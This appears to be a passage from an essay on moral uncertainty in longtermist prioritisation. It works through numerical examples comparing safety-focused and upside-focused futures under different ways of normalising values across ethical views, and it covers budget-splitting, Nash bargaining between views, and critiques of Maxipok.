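Suppose someone gives each view a credence of one third and has to choose between two options. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of eutopia (a near-best future, valued at 1), a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future.

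| | No limits | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused option | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Upside-focused option | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999 | −333 |

On this scale, the upside-focused option is far worse than extinction. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the ceiling-only view, where a 10% chance of an outcome worth −10,000 subtracts 1,000. The safety-focused option would still rank higher even if she gave that view a credence of only 1 in 5,000 and split the rest equally between the other two.

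Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that averaging across moral views has the same fanaticism problem as expected value. People usually raise that problem about bets on wonderful futures, but here averaging could require extreme caution because of a view that is almost certainly wrong.

### Changing the scale

The score of −333 depends on assuming that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three views. One could instead assume that the gap between the worst future and extinction is equally important on all three, or the gap between the worst future and the best.

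Another way to set the scale is to give every view the same variance. Variance measures how widely a view's values spread around their average, given some prior probability for each outcome. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour this method because they think it comes closest to giving every view an equal say.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare the views in pairs. On both the no-limits and the ceiling-only view, suffering gets worse in proportion to its amount, so the two agree on every trade-off between bad things. That suggests giving the worst future the same value on both, −10,000, which means multiplying all the no-limits values by 10,000. The two views with a ceiling agree about every future better than extinction, so their values can stay as they are. The best future is then worth 10,000 on the no-limits view and 1 on the others.

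The next table applies each method to the values above. The variance calculation assumes a prior probability of 1% for the worst future and 33% for each of the other three outcomes. Extinction scores 0 in every row, but the units differ between rows.

| What the views have in common | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
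| Gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Gap between the worst and best futures | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Variance | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Values matched in pairs | 167 | 1,667 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise found that the safety-focused option is only slightly ahead when they normalize values by variance, and that the upside-focused option is well ahead when they match values in pairs.

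### Which scale is best?

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject all three methods that equalise a gap between two outcomes, because the results depend on how large the universe is. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If the best feasible future always counts as 1, then on the no-limits view that discovery cuts the value of saving a million lives to less than a billionth of what it was, while on a view with a low ceiling the value hardly changes. The no-limits view would therefore lose nearly all its influence over everyday choices, even though nobody had found a new argument against it.

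This is a strong objection to the score of −333, but it doesn't show that the upside-focused option is better, because the remaining methods give conflicting results and have problems of their own.

The result under variance depends on the prior probabilities. If each of the four outcomes has a prior probability of 25%, the upside-focused option wins by 0.46 to 0.35. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would use the probabilities a person should have before seeing any evidence, and would apply the same scale to all her decisions. Setting a new scale for each decision can lead her to choose A over B, B over C and then C over A. But the result depends on the prior probability of dystopia, which is hard to determine.

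In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson raises another objection to equalising variance. He argues that methods that avoid directly comparing value between theories can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person finds plausible. He makes the same objection to following only the theory the person finds most likely.

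Matching values in pairs gives a more intuitive scale in one respect, because all three views then assign similar values to the kind of future people can easily imagine. A common-sense utopia is worth 1 on the no-limits view and 0.8 on the others. But the no-limits view then has enormous influence over anything larger. If the other two views split the remaining credence equally, a credence of about 8% in the no-limits view is enough to make the upside-focused option win.

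Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a reply to this. Behind a veil of ignorance about what the universe is like, someone with the no-limits view would most want influence in worlds where people could create far more value than in ours, perhaps infinite value. In exchange, she might accept very little influence here. This reply would make the best futures count for much less, but it relies on a hypothetical bargain across possible worlds.

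The upside-focused option's lead also depends on how much suffering counts. If dystopia were four times as bad on both views without a floor, the upside-focused option would be worse than extinction even with values matched in pairs. MacAskill gives suffering a weight of 4 to 10, but that weight already allows for some moral uncertainty, so building it into each view would partly count that uncertainty twice.

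### Splitting resources

People can avoid needing a common scale by dividing their resources. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose giving each view a share of the budget equal to one's credence in it. Averaging rarely leads to a split. In one of their examples, a donor has 60% credence in a theory on which deworming is five times as good as soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. If the theories share a scale, she would give everything to deworming if she averaged.

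Suppose a foundation with $90 million for work on AI gives equal credence to the three utilitarian views and sets aside $30 million for each. The share for the no-limits view would go to making the best futures more likely, and the share for the ceiling-only view would go to preventing dystopia. If survival would usually lead to a common-sense utopia, the share for the view with both a ceiling and a floor might go to preventing extinction. Preventing dystopia counts as improving the future in the two-factor model, so two thirds of the budget would then go to Flourishing and one third to Surviving.

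That split doesn't reflect the size of either problem. It can also waste money when views oppose each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which opposes creating anyone. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. Spending it all on mosquito nets would be better on both views, although it isn't the best use of the money on either.

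Something similar could happen with AI. Someone might be torn between a view on which humanity's survival is very good and a suffering-focused view on which it is bad. If she funded both work to prevent extinction and a campaign against that work, she might achieve nothing. On both views, it would be better for her to reduce the chance of extreme suffering in futures where humanity survives.

### Bargaining between views

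Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore model the decision as a bargain between the views. Each view starts with its share of the budget, and a deal goes ahead only if every view involved does at least as well as it would by spending alone. To choose among possible deals, they use a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies the views' gains and picks the deal with the largest product. A deal that gives two views gains of 4 each, for a product of 16, beats one that gives them gains of 2 and 6, for a product of 12.

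This rule doesn't need a common scale. Multiplying one view's values by ten multiplies the product for every deal by ten, so the same deal still has the highest product. A view therefore can't dominate just because its numbers are enormous.

Bargaining favours AI projects that are valuable on several views. For example, *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests international agreements to delay artificial general intelligence, giving humanity more time to deliberate about the future. A delay might also give researchers more time to prevent a takeover. Suppose one view favours preventing extinction, the other favours achieving the best futures, and each is allotted $30 million. Suppose also that, on each view, a dollar spent on delay does 60% as much good as a dollar spent on that view's favourite project, and the other view's favourite does no good. Spending the combined $60 million on delay is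 then as good, on each view, as spending $36 million on its favourite project, compared with $30 million if the money is spent separately.

Some choices, like the one between the safety-focused and upside-focused options, can't be split. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a lottery in which each view's chance of being selected equals the person's credence in it. In the three-view example, she would have a one-third chance of choosing the upside-focused option, which creates about a 3.3% chance of dystopia. In another version, she picks whichever option is most likely to win the lottery, which here is the safety-focused one. But if her credence in the no-limits view rose to 51%, she would pick the upside-focused option, however terrible dystopia would be on the other views.

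The ceiling-only view could prevent this by trading influence over other decisions for the safety-focused option. So the outcome depends on which decisions the views can bargain over together. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss an objection from Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who imagine a person called Jenny. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She is equally torn between total utilitarianism and a common-sense view. On the utilitarian view, where the money goes matters much more than whether she kills, and on the common-sense view the reverse is true.

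If the two views bargain over both choices together, Jenny lets two people die and funds work on extinction risk. If they bargain over each choice separately, an even lottery settles each one, and she might kill one person and give the money to homeless people. On both views, that outcome is worse than the joint bargain. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that the views should bargain over all the plans a person can decide on at that moment. For a foundation, this would mean setting its whole AI budget at once instead of judging each grant separately.

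Rethink Priorities' approach applies to uncertainty about attitudes to risk as well as about what is valuable. *How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty* suggests that one might need more than 90% confidence in one way of making decisions before the alternatives stop mattering. If no option does well under many approaches, Rethink Priorities may divide its resources proportionally among the reasonable ones. Users can try this with its *Moral Parliament Tool*, where they assign delegates to different worldviews and the delegates decide how to divide money among charitable projects.

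### Does uncertainty favour caution?

In the three-view example, the case for the safety-focused option depends on dystopia. Suppose the upside-focused option had a 30% chance of extinction and no chance of dystopia. It would be better on every view than before, so preventing dystopia is worthwhile whichever view is right. It would also score higher than the safety-focused option on every scale in the table, including the one that produced −333, where it would lead by 0.70 to 0.53, so avoiding extinction alone would not be enough reason to choose safety.

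With the same values, suppose that Surviving is 0.80 and every surviving future is a common-sense utopia, so there is no chance of dystopia. On either view with a ceiling, solving non-Flourishing gains as much as solving non-Surviving. For someone who gives equal credence to all three views, solving non-Flourishing gains 3.5 times as much if the gap between extinction and the best future is the same on each view, about 6 times as much under variance, and about 15,000 times as much with values matched in pairs. So becoming less sure makes improving the future more important for someone who was sure that value has a low ceiling. For someone who was sure that it has no ceiling, the ratio of the two gains falls from about 40,000, so averting catastrophe becomes relatively more important.

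*Beyond Existential Risk* argues from moral uncertainty against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule would make sense if nearly every future were either close to the best or close to worthless, and nothing could change that. But when the three views are put on a common scale, with extinction at 0 and the best future at 1, a common-sense utopia has an average value of 0.53. Extinction would therefore lose 0.53 relative to that utopia, and reaching the best future would gain almost as much, 0.47.

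Uncertainty about suffering gives clearer support for extra weight on the downside, although the amount again depends on the scale used to compare the views. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that suffering counts the same as happiness or ten times as much. If the scale sets the value of happiness at 1 on both views, suffering gets an average weight of 5.5. If it instead sets the badness of suffering at 1, happiness is worth either 1 or 0.1, which averages 0.55, so suffering counts only about 1.8 times as much as happiness. Both weights are above 1 because neither view counts suffering for less than happiness.

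Averting extinction is different because plausible views imply opposite adjustments to its weight. Caution about the state of the world can double the weight, while strong suffering-focused views can make it negative. MacAskill argues in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2019) that moral uncertainty alone doesn't straightforwardly yield practical conclusions, partly because there are several reasonable ways to compare theories. Someone who gives averting extinction a weight above 1 therefore has to defend her credences in the competing views and the scale she uses to compare them.
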